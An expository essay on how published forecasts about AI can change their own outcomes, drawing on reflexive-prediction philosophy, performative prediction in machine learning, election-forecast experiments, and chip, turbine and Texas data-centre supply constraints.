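# How far AI forecasts depend on the people who read them

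## How a published forecast can change its own outcome

A weather forecast can change how many people carry umbrellas, but it has no effect on the weather. A forecast that a bank will fail, however, can cause the failure. Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so no bank can repay everyone on the same day. If enough customers believe the forecast and try to withdraw their savings, the bank runs out of cash and fails. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) fall at various points between these two cases, because their readers include investors, governments, employers and AI companies, some of whom can change what happens next.

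A forecast is *reflexive* if publishing it changes the probability of the outcome it describes. It is *self-fulfilling* if publication moves the outcome towards the forecast, and *self-defeating* if it moves the outcome away. The bank forecast is self-fulfilling. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes the usual example of a self-defeating forecast, from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe him and use their land for other things, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise a little.

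Three conditions have to hold before any of this can happen: the forecast is public, its readers believe it, and those readers can and do respond. Belief matters separately from publication because, as Harel points out, a forecast can sit in plain view while everyone who could act on it thinks it is wrong. (Belief needn't mean certainty. A depositor who gives the rumour one chance in ten may still decide that joining the queue is the cheaper mistake.)

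Whether a forecast can change its own outcome depends less on its subject than on whether anybody can affect the outcome in time. This is the main difference between forecasts about rain and forecasts about banks, since nobody can change Tuesday's rain. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, drew the line between nature and human affairs, noting that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. But a forecast in physics can also defeat itself. Harel imagines a physicist forecasting an asteroid strike in 100 days, which spurs an engineer to invent a way of preventing it. Harel also gives a real example from zoology. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to go extinct soon. Governments and other organisations stepped in, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the species no longer endangered, though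 its survival alone cannot show whether the efforts saved it or the forecasts were too gloomy. Chipmakers, too, could affect the outcome of Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years.

### What counts as reflexive

Merton, a sociologist, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it with an invented bank in 1932 that was solvent until a rumour of insolvency led its depositors to withdraw their money. He defined it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the belief true, so the belief must start out false. The definition covers more than published forecasts, including, for example, a student so sure of failing that he worries instead of studying. But it excludes forecasts that already had a fair chance of coming true. If a newspaper's warning raised a shaky bank's chance of failing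 from 40% to 90%, the warning did great damage, but it was not false at the outset. Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

Buck's 1963 definition of a reflexive forecast covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. According to Harel, it has four conditions. First, the forecast would have turned out true instead of false, or false instead of true, if its publicity had been different. Second, people would not have held the relevant beliefs without the publicity. Third, people believed the forecast and acted on it, or would have if they had heard it. Fourth, something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected. The fourth condition excludes some AI forecasts that influence their own outcomes. Suppose a company announces a date for a new system because it expects the announcement to attract staff and money,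 and everyone watching expects the same. Under Buck's definition, the forecast isn't reflexive, however much the announcement helped the company meet the date, because nothing surprising happened.

In 1973, Romanos asked only whether the way a forecast was published helped cause it to come true or false. This criterion also covers odd cases in which no reader reacts to the forecast. Harel imagines a scholar who forecasts the number of papers in a group of journals. The forecast would have been one too high, but the scholar publishes it in one of those journals, and the extra paper makes it correct.

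Buck and Romanos both required that publication switch a forecast between true and false, but Kopec's *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011) argues that this requirement is too strict. In his example, Smith leads Jones in a presidential election by nine votes among people who have made up their minds, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. If no forecast is published, Smith wins with a probability above 99.9%, since Jones needs all ten coins. If an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones, who now wins with a probability above 99.9%. Yet the announcement is not sufficient to change the result, because the coins could still fall in a way that leaves the winner the same. Kopec therefore calls a forecast "weakly reflexive" if its publication changes the probability of the event at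 all, and "strongly reflexive" only if publication is sufficient to reverse the result.

Reflexivity in the weak sense comes in degrees, which is necessary for comparing forecasts. But almost every widely read forecast about human affairs is reflexive in this sense, because publishing it changes at least one probability. Knowing how large the change is therefore tells us much more than knowing only that a forecast is reflexive.

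Forecasts of AI adoption or spending are numbers, and for them how far the outcome moved is more informative than the odds of an exact hit. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) builds an example on experiments by Marwell and Ames, who in 1981 tested the prediction that people will contribute nothing to a public good if they can leave others to pay. Participants usually gave between 40% and 60% of their resources, though economics graduate students gave about 20%. Lowe then imagines an experimenter who tells only one group about the prediction. That group gives 20%, while the rest give around 50%. The chance that everyone gives exactly 0% is still close to nil, but the prediction has moved the informed group more than half of the way from 50% to 0%.

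### Forecasts that come true although readers react

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that the tools of economics and statistics could not produce reliable economic forecasts. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), his reason was that any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. A forecaster might try to allow for this reaction, but readers would then react to the adjusted forecast, and the forecaster would have to adjust again, apparently without end.

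Herbert Simon's paper on elections and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), on prices, answered this worry a generation later. Both treated the outcome as a function of the published forecast. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's notation, *y* = *R*(*ŷ*), where *ŷ* is the forecast, *y* is the outcome, and *R* describes how readers respond. A forecast comes true after publication if *R*(*ŷ*) = *ŷ*, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

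Suppose someone publishes a forecast that *x*% of companies will use some AI product next year, and actual adoption is then 10 + 0.5*x* per cent, because companies that hear their rivals are buying tend to buy too. A forecast of 40% leads to 30% adoption and is wrong, while a forecast of 20% leads to 10 + 10 = 20% and is right. Now suppose companies react the other way, perhaps because they would rather let other buyers find the faults first, and adoption is 30 − 0.5*x* per cent. A forecast of 40% then leads to 10% adoption, while a forecast of 20% leads to 30 − 10 = 20% and is right again.

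A forecast that matches its own outcome also exists for other formulas, as long as *R* is continuous (a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump). A share must be between 0% and 100%, so the outcome is at or above a forecast of 0% and at or below a forecast of 100%. At some forecast in that range, the outcome must therefore equal the forecast. For a single number, this follows from the intermediate value theorem in calculus. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

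The forecaster does not have to find the right value by trial and error. Buck thought that the theorem required a series of adjusted forecasts that converged on the answer, but *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) replied that he had misunderstood it. Suppose readers react more strongly, so that adoption is 50 − 1.5*x* when the published forecast is *x*%. A forecast of 22% then leads to 17% adoption, a corrected forecast of 17% leads to 24.5%, and a forecast of 24.5% leads to 13.25%. Each correction moves the forecast further from 20%, which would have come true if published first, because 50 − 1.5 × 20 = 20.

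Critics have attacked the continuity assumption most. Some of the objections that Harel collects are about whole numbers. In a town of ten voters, for example, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. These objections matter little if the group is large and an approximately correct forecast is good enough. Thresholds are a more serious problem. Shops price goods at $39.99 because many customers balk at $40, and readers of forecasts may react to certain numbers in the same way. If adoption is 30% after any forecast below 20%, and 10% after any forecast of 20% or more, then no forecast comes true. Uncertainty is another problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Finally, readers who want a forecast to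 fail can always make it fail, because they act after seeing it.

Even where a correct forecast exists, it is hard to find, because the forecaster would have to know *R*, including how far readers will believe what they read. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that every degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Suppose half of the companies in the first example ignore the forecast, so that adoption is 10 + 0.25*x*. The forecast that comes true then drops from 20% to about 13%. I know of no forecaster of AI who could write down such a function with any confidence.

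Some situations have more than one correct forecast. If a trusted source tells depositors that their bank is sound, they leave their money in it and the bank survives, but if the source says the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause the failure. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, and people who do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers who avoid a road where they expect a jam. In a group of only trackers, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even if the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome privately, so the forecaster is choosing the outcome as well as predicting it.

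### What a correct forecast does not show

If adoption without a forecast would have been 10% under the first of the two formulas for which 20% came true, and 30% under the second, then publishing the same correct number raised adoption by ten percentage points in one case and lowered it by ten in the other. The forecast would have been equally accurate if companies had ignored it and adopted at 20% anyway. So we can't tell from a forecast's accuracy whether it affected the outcome. Even when a forecast is wrong, its readers may not be the cause, and the wheat economist's might have been wrong even if nobody had read it.

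A forecast that pools many people's judgements can also change its own outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) includes a model of a prediction market, in which traders bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. As long as each trader is small, the market settles close to a fixed point, where the price matches the event's probability after people have reacted to the price. The price can therefore be nearly right even if it has changed that probability.

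Readers' reactions also change how strongly a successful forecast supports the theory behind it. Kopec works through an election with three voters, A, B and C, each of whom will toss a coin between candidates X and Y. An analyst who thinks that A will vote for X forecasts a win for X. If the analyst doesn't publish the forecast, X's victory is three times as likely if the theory about A is right as if it is wrong (3/4 against 1/4). If hearing the forecast makes B vote for X instead of tossing a coin, the victory is only twice as likely (1 against 1/2), so it supports the theory less. Kopec constructs other reactions under which X's victory supports the theory more strongly, or even counts against it. If publication alone guarantees the event, the event is not evidence for or against the theory. For similar reasons, an investment boom that follows a famous forecast of one may be weaker evidence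 for the theory behind the forecast than it appears.

A forecaster can allow for readers' reactions by making a *conditional forecast*, which gives the outcome if a stated policy or response does or does not occur. For example, a forecaster might say that unemployment will reach 8% if the government changes nothing. If the government then acts and unemployment stays low, the forecast has not failed, but nobody can check any longer whether it was right.

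### Four families of AI forecast

*Timeline* forecasts give a date for a milestone, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Forecasters define AGI differently, so two people who name the same year may have different events in mind. *Capability* forecasts describe what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, usually as measured by a test. *Adoption* forecasts estimate how many companies or people will use AI and how that will affect jobs and profits. *Risk* forecasts give a probability of harm, including human extinction, and the people who publish them generally hope that somebody will act and prove them wrong. A single forecast of any of these kinds can move different groups of readers in opposite directions, as when an early date for AGI attracts investors and alarms regulators.

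## Measuring how much an outcome depends on a forecast's readers

A warning of catastrophe may push a regulator and a laboratory in opposite directions, so comparing AI forecasts requires an estimate for each group of readers as well as a total. The measure below gives both. We devised this measure ourselves rather than taking it from a published paper, and nobody has tested it. It helps by splitting a vague claim, such as "investors read this and reacted", into four parts that we can check separately.

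An *audience* is a group of readers able to act on a forecast, such as investors or regulators. Its effect on the outcome is the product of four factors:

effect = reach × shift in belief × action per unit of belief × leverage

Reach is the share of the audience that sees the forecast, with members weighted by their power to act, so one large fund counts for more than a thousand small savers. The shift in belief is how far the forecast changes those readers' minds. The third factor is how much they change their actions for each point their belief moves. Leverage is how much each unit of action changes the outcome before *resolution*, the date and test that decide whether the forecast was right. It depends heavily on *lead time*, the time between deciding to build something and having it in use. Because the factors multiply, the whole effect is zero if any factor is zero. A government may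 read a forecast, believe it and spend billions, but it won't affect the outcome if the money takes five years to work and the forecast resolves in two.

An effect is positive if it moves the outcome towards the forecast and negative if it moves the outcome away. If the forecast is of an event, "towards" means the event becomes more likely. If the forecast is a number, it means the result is nearer to the published figure than it would otherwise have been.

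### Net and gross dependence

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if nobody publishes a warning. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Somebody then publishes one, and two audiences react.

| Audience | Reach | Shift in belief | Action per point of belief | Leverage | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 0.5 | 10 points more worried about catastrophe | inspect 2% more AI systems | −0.4 points per extra 1% inspected | −4 points |
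| Laboratories | 1 | 5 points more confident that a rival is close | spend 3% more on speed | +0.2 points per extra 1% spent | +3 points |

The two audiences draw different conclusions from the same text. If AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, it will also be valuable, so a laboratory may decide that it should build it first.

*Net dependence* is the sum of the effects with their signs, here −4 + 3 = −1 point. It estimates *outcome dependence*, the difference between a world where the forecast is published and believed and one where it is not. The warning has lowered the risk from 20% to 19%, so it is slightly self-defeating. *Gross dependence* is the sum of the effects without their signs, here 4 + 3 = 7 points.

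A second warning might reach only a few weak regulators, who cut the risk by one point, while no laboratory notices it. Its net dependence is also −1, but its gross dependence is 1. If a court then halves the regulators' powers, the second warning still lowers the risk by half a point, but the first now raises it by one point, because the regulators' effect has shrunk from −4 to −2 and the laboratories' effect is still +3. A small net figure can therefore result from large opposing effects that nearly cancel. Estimation errors also matter more in such cases. If each effect in the table could be a quarter larger or smaller, the first warning's net figure could lie anywhere from −2.75 to +0.75, so we wouldn't know its sign.

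Gross dependence varies with how finely we divide the audiences. If some regulators respond to the warning by loosening their rules to help domestic firms, counting them as a separate audience raises the gross figure but doesn't change the net figure. We can therefore compare gross figures only between forecasts whose audiences we have divided in the same way.

### Performative prediction

Researchers in machine learning call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea a mathematical form. In one of its examples, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges that applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a model's data change, the usual remedy is to retrain it on the new data, but the retrained model changes the data again.

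Whether this process ever settles depends on how strongly people react. Write *θ* for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from using it. The data are *ε*-sensitive if, for any two settings of the parameters,

*W*₁(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ*′)) ≤ *ε* ‖*θ* − *θ*′‖

The left side is the "earth mover's distance" between the two distributions, the least work needed to reshape one into the other if they were heaps of earth. Under this condition, a small change in the model can't cause a disproportionately large change in the data. If *ε* is zero, people don't react to the model, so changing it leaves the distribution of the data the same.

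Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, where *γ* measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its lowest point and *β* limits how fast the slope of the error can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the distance shrinks if *εβ*/*γ* is below one. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is dropped.

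For a single published number judged by squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that *ε* is less than 1. This explains why the adoption forecasts in the previous section behaved differently. When adoption was 10 + 0.5*x*, a forecaster who started at 40% and kept correcting would have published 30%, 25% and 22.5%, halving the distance to the correct 20% each time. When adoption was 50 − 1.5*x*, each correction multiplied the distance by 1.5.

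An unstable forecast can have a smaller error than a stable one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In a version with our own numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecaster announces 50%, and the chance of heads rises by one percentage point for every ten points added to the announcement. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, because announcing it makes the chance of heads 72.2%. Announcing 75% produces a chance of only 72.5%, but gives a slightly lower average squared error (0.2000 against 0.2006) because it makes the coin easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by influencing the outcome "steering", and distinguish it from learning.

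According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, an expert whose single public forecast can influence the outcome generally gets the best expected score by reporting something other than their real belief. If the event is yes-or-no and the expert's influence has a known limit, a different scoring formula can bring the best-scoring report as close as we like to one that matches the expert's belief, with the report's own influence taken into account. This is impossible when there are more than two possible outcomes.

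### Performative power

Sensitivity describes the people who react, and a related measure describes whoever makes the predictions. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a company's performative power over its users as

*P* = max over *f* of the average over users *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))]

where *f* is a change that the company could make to its algorithm, *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what that user would do after the change. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since the company may be able to approach the largest value without reaching it.) Distances are never negative, so opposite reactions don't cancel. If a video site's new algorithm makes half of its viewers watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less, total viewing stays the same but performative power is at least ten minutes. This makes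 it a relative of gross dependence, with every user counted as a separate audience.

An example in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review shows how reach enters the calculation. In online experiments, consistently ranking the top search result lower cut its traffic by as much as 66%. If the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result, that lower figure, about 53%, can be used for both. If 80% of a website's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, Google can shift about 0.53 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 30%, of the site's search traffic. The first three factors of the yardstick similarly estimate how much a forecast can change what its readers do. Leverage is needed to get from that change to a change in the outcome.

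Competition reduces performative power. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, two companies that offer perfect substitutes have no performative power, because users go wherever they get the better deal. Readers don't choose between forecasters in that way, so this result doesn't apply to forecasts, but a lone authoritative forecast probably does move people more than one of thirty that disagree. In another model in the same paper, when all the companies collude, their separate powers add up to that of a monopoly. Forecasters who all publish the same date might have a similar combined effect without colluding.

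Much of the rest doesn't transfer to a public forecast about AI. A bank can retrain its model on the outcomes of thousands of predictions about individuals, whereas a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 resolves once. Forecasters do revise such dates, but usually in response to news rather than the outcome, so revision isn't retraining in the mathematical sense. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, but readers who took a first warning seriously may dismiss the fifth. Nor can anyone publish a forecast to only a random half of the world's investors and governments, the way a website can test an algorithm on a random half of its users.

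### An experiment with election forecasts

Elections are better suited to measurement because researchers can show different people different odds. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) asked whether a forecast that one candidate will probably win discourages people from voting. Their paper has evidence on all four factors, though of very uneven quality.

To measure belief, researchers showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel an imaginary Senate race. They randomly assigned people to see a candidate's expected share of the vote, the chance of winning that followed from it, or both. A 55% share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% expected 64.6%, a landslide.

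To measure whether forecasts change voting, the researchers ran a five-round game with 1,171 people, who each received $15 at the start. In each round, the researchers randomly assigned players to one of two teams and showed them a random probability of their team winning. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved the team's chances, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. A lead of 20 points over even odds reduced voting by 3.4% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 5.1%), and a lead of 40 points reduced it by 6.9% (3.6% to 10.2%). Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect. Players seem to have judged roughly whether their vote might matter. They weren't calculating their interests precisely, since a player out to maximise winnings would have voted only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%.

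The drop in voting was about the same whether a player's team was ahead or behind. If a forecast reaches both sides equally, its effects on who wins should therefore roughly cancel, however many people stay at home. Westwood and colleagues argue that reach was unequal in the 2016 presidential election, because the websites that published win probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences. Suppose that each candidate has half of the voters, and that a forecast giving the leader a 90% chance reaches 60% of the leader's supporters and 30% of the opponent's. If it cuts voting by 6.9% among the people it reaches, the leader loses about 2.1 points of margin because their own supporters stay at home and gains about 1.0 because the opponent's do. The net dependence is roughly −1 point, and the gross dependence is 3.1. Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Florida by between 0.2 and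 1.2 points, so leverage was high. However, the 60% and 30% in this example are invented, and the 6.9% comes from a game.

The study met strong objections, which the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed in a blog post, *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The forecaster Nate Silver complained that people in the experiment were underconfident, not overconfident. He had a point, since people who saw an 87% chance put the candidate's likelihood of winning at only 69.9% on average, though they also expected a landslide. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, reported no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people (*p* = 0.13). A commenter pointed out that 93% of people asked about the imaginary Senate race had said they would vote, which left little room for any effect, and that saying so takes no effort.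 Gelman thought Urminsky and Shen's estimate was too noisy to settle the matter, and concluded that he didn't know whether such forecasts could swing an election.

Another of Urminsky's objections applies well beyond elections. In a close race, a few abstentions could change the result, but the forecast is near 50% and does little to mislead people. In a lopsided race, the forecast misleads people more, but far more of them would have to stay at home to change the result. Multiplying the largest plausible shift in belief by the largest plausible effect per abstention therefore gives a total effect that could never occur.

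Experiments in real elections have had mixed results. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed people polls with either a close race or a comfortable lead. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race but not turnout, and a much larger trial during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between beliefs about closeness and turnout. The researchers caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how far the polls changed beliefs. *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, a telephone experiment in seven states, found that turnout rose when callers described a type of contest as decided by fewer votes. These results make it plausible that forecasts affect turnout, but the 6.9% could be far too high for a real election. The third factor of the yardstick is evidently hard to estimate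 even with random assignment and thousands of participants.

### Where the yardstick can mislead

The yardstick adds up each audience's reaction to the forecast but leaves out how audiences react to one another. In the catastrophe example, regulators might tighten their rules further because they see laboratories speeding up, an effect that neither audience would produce alone. The search-engine calculation avoids this problem by assuming that one user's clicks don't influence another's, which is reasonable for people searching alone at home but a bad assumption for investors.

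*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a preprint on prediction markets, argues that a market's forecast organises behaviour only after it becomes common knowledge, meaning that people know about it and know that others do too. A jump from 19% to 50% within a day, for example, publicly reclassifies an event from unlikely to plausible. On this account, an unchanged forecast could circulate for months with almost no effect and then have a large one once it became common knowledge.

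No single figure for "action per unit of belief" can describe even a single audience if it acts only at a threshold. A ministry may do nothing while its estimate of a risk rises from 1% to 9%, then ban something at 10%. Retraining doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In an extreme case that Perdomo and colleagues constructed, repeated retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened if the forecast had not been published. In the voting game, players who saw even odds served as the comparison group. A famous AI forecast has no such group, and the same event often causes both the forecast and the reaction. For example, an impressive new system may lead an analyst to raise a prediction and investors to buy shares on the same afternoon. Conditional forecasts help only in part. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper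 Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers forecasts that take the audience's action as given. Such a forecast has no further influence only if it affects the outcome through that action alone. A forecast of unemployment "if the government does nothing" doesn't meet this condition if employers also read it and change their hiring.

Multiplying the four factors also multiplies their errors. If each factor could be twice or half its estimated value, the product could be sixteen times too large or too small. For AI forecasts, the measure can therefore indicate the direction of an effect and its rough order of magnitude, but not a precise figure.

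### Three grades of evidence

There are three grades of evidence that readers changed an outcome. The strongest is an *experiment*, in which researchers randomly select who sees the forecast and measure what people do afterwards. Experiments with real decisions provide the strongest evidence, followed by games played for money, then questions about intentions.

The next kind of evidence is a *dated record* of a forecast published at a known time and a later action by someone who had seen it. The record is stronger if the people who acted named the forecast as a reason, or if nothing else happened at that moment. On the night of the 2018 midterm elections, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because its model had processed partial counts incorrectly. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting market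 PredictIt then passed 50%, and yields on American government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The forecast was a mistake, so real news about the result can't explain the movement, although some traders may have misread the same counts themselves.

The lowest grade, *argument only*, applies when someone has described a plausible way for a forecast to change its outcome, but no record shows that anyone acted on the forecast. Such an argument may well be right, and large effects can leave no trace if readers never explain their decisions.

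A single case can involve more than one grade of evidence. An experiment supports the claim that win probabilities reduced voting in a game. The claim that they may have affected the 2016 election also relies on surveys, web traffic data and a good deal of argument.

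## Forecasts of chips, power and data-centre construction

Chip production and electricity supply limit how much hardware AI companies can run, so forecasts of that hardware seem closer to weather forecasts than to rumours about banks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, rates trends in computing power among the most robust signals of AI progress. Some well-known models of when AGI will arrive take those trends as an input. If factories and power stations fix the totals, leverage is close to zero, and it hardly matters how many people read the forecast or how strongly they believe it.

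Forecasts of the world's total chips, power and data-centre construction over the next year depend little on the people who read them. Forecasts for a single site depend on their readers more. Seven-year forecasts also depend on their readers, because suppliers decide how many factories to build partly by reading forecasts of demand.

### How long the equipment takes

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, according to SemiWiki. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, but Mujtaba reports in *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* that Wei expected shortages into 2027 and beyond.

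Processors also need advanced packaging, which joins them to their memory. According to t.media, Wei said demand for TSMC's main packaging technology was growing by about 80% a year and the company was racing to triple its capacity. At that rate, demand would triple in less than two years. Micron, one of the main makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use, told investors in December 2025 that it expected supplies to stay tight beyond 2026.

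Power equipment can take even longer. Many data-centre developers want to generate their own electricity from gas, but by November 2026 the average wait for a gas turbine in the United States was six years, according to Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. Before the rush, the usual wait was two to three years, according to the US Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production*. Among manufacturers, Siemens Energy gave a wait of three years or more, as Penrod reported in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026), while GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine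 waits past five years*.

Data centres that rely on the grid face the same problem. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that building a transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years, and found that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer factories by 50%, but only by 2030.

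### One campus, one year ahead and five

In September 2026 the software and cloud company Oracle told investors that it had six of the eight buildings at an AI campus in Abilene, Texas. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) cites an estimate of 618 megawatts (MW) for those six from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres. At the same average of 103 MW per building, all eight would have about 824 MW.

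Suppose an analyst had published two forecasts that day, one of 824 MW in twelve months and one of 1,648 MW in five years. The second would require another campus of the same size. The forecasts make the owner keener to expand, so the chance that it orders the second campus rises from 30% to 50% (both figures are invented). They also make local officials more worried about the grid.

The owner's enthusiasm doesn't affect the twelve-month figure, because a campus takes longer than that to plan, supply and build, but the officials can still affect it. If publication adds ten percentage points to the chance that they delay the last two buildings by more than a year, expected capacity falls by 0.1 × 206 MW, or about 21 MW. Net dependence is −21 MW and gross dependence is 21 MW.

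Over five years the owner matters more. Suppose a second campus has a 60% chance of running by 2031 if the owner orders it now. That chance is doubtful because, at the average American wait, a turbine ordered in September 2026 arrives in 2032. To meet the date, the owner would need grid power, smaller machines or somebody else's place in the queue. The owner's greater willingness adds about 99 MW (0.2 × 0.6 × 824). If the officials' worries cut the 60% to 50%, that removes about 41 MW (0.5 × 0.1 × 824). Net dependence is now +58 MW and gross dependence is 140 MW.

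The same readers, with the same beliefs, therefore have a small negative effect on the first forecast and a larger positive effect on the second. Within a year, the decisions still open are whether the last buildings start on time, how quickly the owner fills them with chips, and who rents the capacity. Within five years, the owner can also choose a new site, a new source of power and perhaps another chip supplier.

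Epoch estimates that the last two buildings came online around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this. An estimate of what is already running, such as the 618 MW, depends on its readers as little as any other number in this field. They may use it to plan another campus, but they can't change how many buildings stood in Abilene in September.

### Easier to subtract than to add

In the short run, then, readers can cancel an order, postpone a building or refuse a permit, but they can't use more equipment than exists. The supply can be stretched a little. Reuters found companies reviving mothballed turbines and converting retired jet engines. In April 2026 the AI infrastructure firm Crusoe ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines, with a combined capacity of 650 MW. Since spring 2025 the Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä has sold American data centres around 3 gigawatts (GW) of gas-engine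 generators. But an analyst at Enverus, an energy research firm, told Reuters that the second-hand market had too few machines to make up for much of the delay.

Scarcity also means that the world total need not fall when forecasts lead readers to order less. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect turbine factories to have capacity for about 87 GW in 2028 and demand to be 129 GW. Nearly a third of that demand could disappear without leaving any factory idle. If a frightened investor cancels an order, the manufacturer sells the turbine to the next customer. S&P Global quotes a manager at Mitsubishi Power as saying in the summer of 2026 that the bottleneck across the whole supply chain was capacity, "not the demand or the capital".

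Much of what readers do in a shortage changes who gets the equipment. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, told Reuters that prices for new, used and refurbished equipment had all risen significantly in two years, and rural electricity co-operatives now compete with data centres for the same machines. Likewise, a processor that one company gives up goes to another, and export controls can move supply between countries. A forecast of how much computing power a named company will have in a year is therefore much more reflexive than a forecast of the world total. A company that believes it is falling behind can outbid its rivals, but its gain and their loss will cancel out in the total.

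This protection would weaken if demand fell far enough to clear the backlog. Moving equipment also takes time, because a turbine that a developer cannot use in one state needs a site, a gas supply and a permit in another.

### The Texas queue

Texas has given readers of a forecast a chance to block construction on a large scale. Anyone who wants to connect a big new user of electricity to the grid that covers most of the state must apply to its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Together, the applications amount to a forecast of demand. By August 2026 they had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). According to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026), the state's record demand was 91 GW and more than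 1,800 projects were waiting.

Few people probably took the total literally. The data centres' share was about 427 GW, which would use about 3,700 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if it ran constantly, about four times the roughly 945 TWh that the IEA projected for all the world's data centres in 2030. Kern reports that Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A place in the queue is valuable even to a developer who may never build, and some developers have filed duplicate requests. A 2025 state law now makes applicants disclose these duplicates, prove that they control a site and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need.

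On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott halted new data-centre connections until regulators had audited every project. He gave the size of the queue as a reason and said that such growth could endanger the grid. Even a fifth of the 474 GW in the queue would have doubled the record demand, so he could act without believing the whole figure. Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) gives the research firm BloombergNEF's estimate that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion. The firm also estimated that the pause put 20% of the US pipeline at risk (Walton, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, 2026).

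This is an unusually good dated record of a self-defeating forecast, because Abbott cited the number when he acted. But he had other reasons too. Some data centres had failed to answer a state survey about their water and power, and communities across Texas had been fighting projects all year, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes. New York had already begun a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Abbott might have ordered the audit even if the queue had been half as long.

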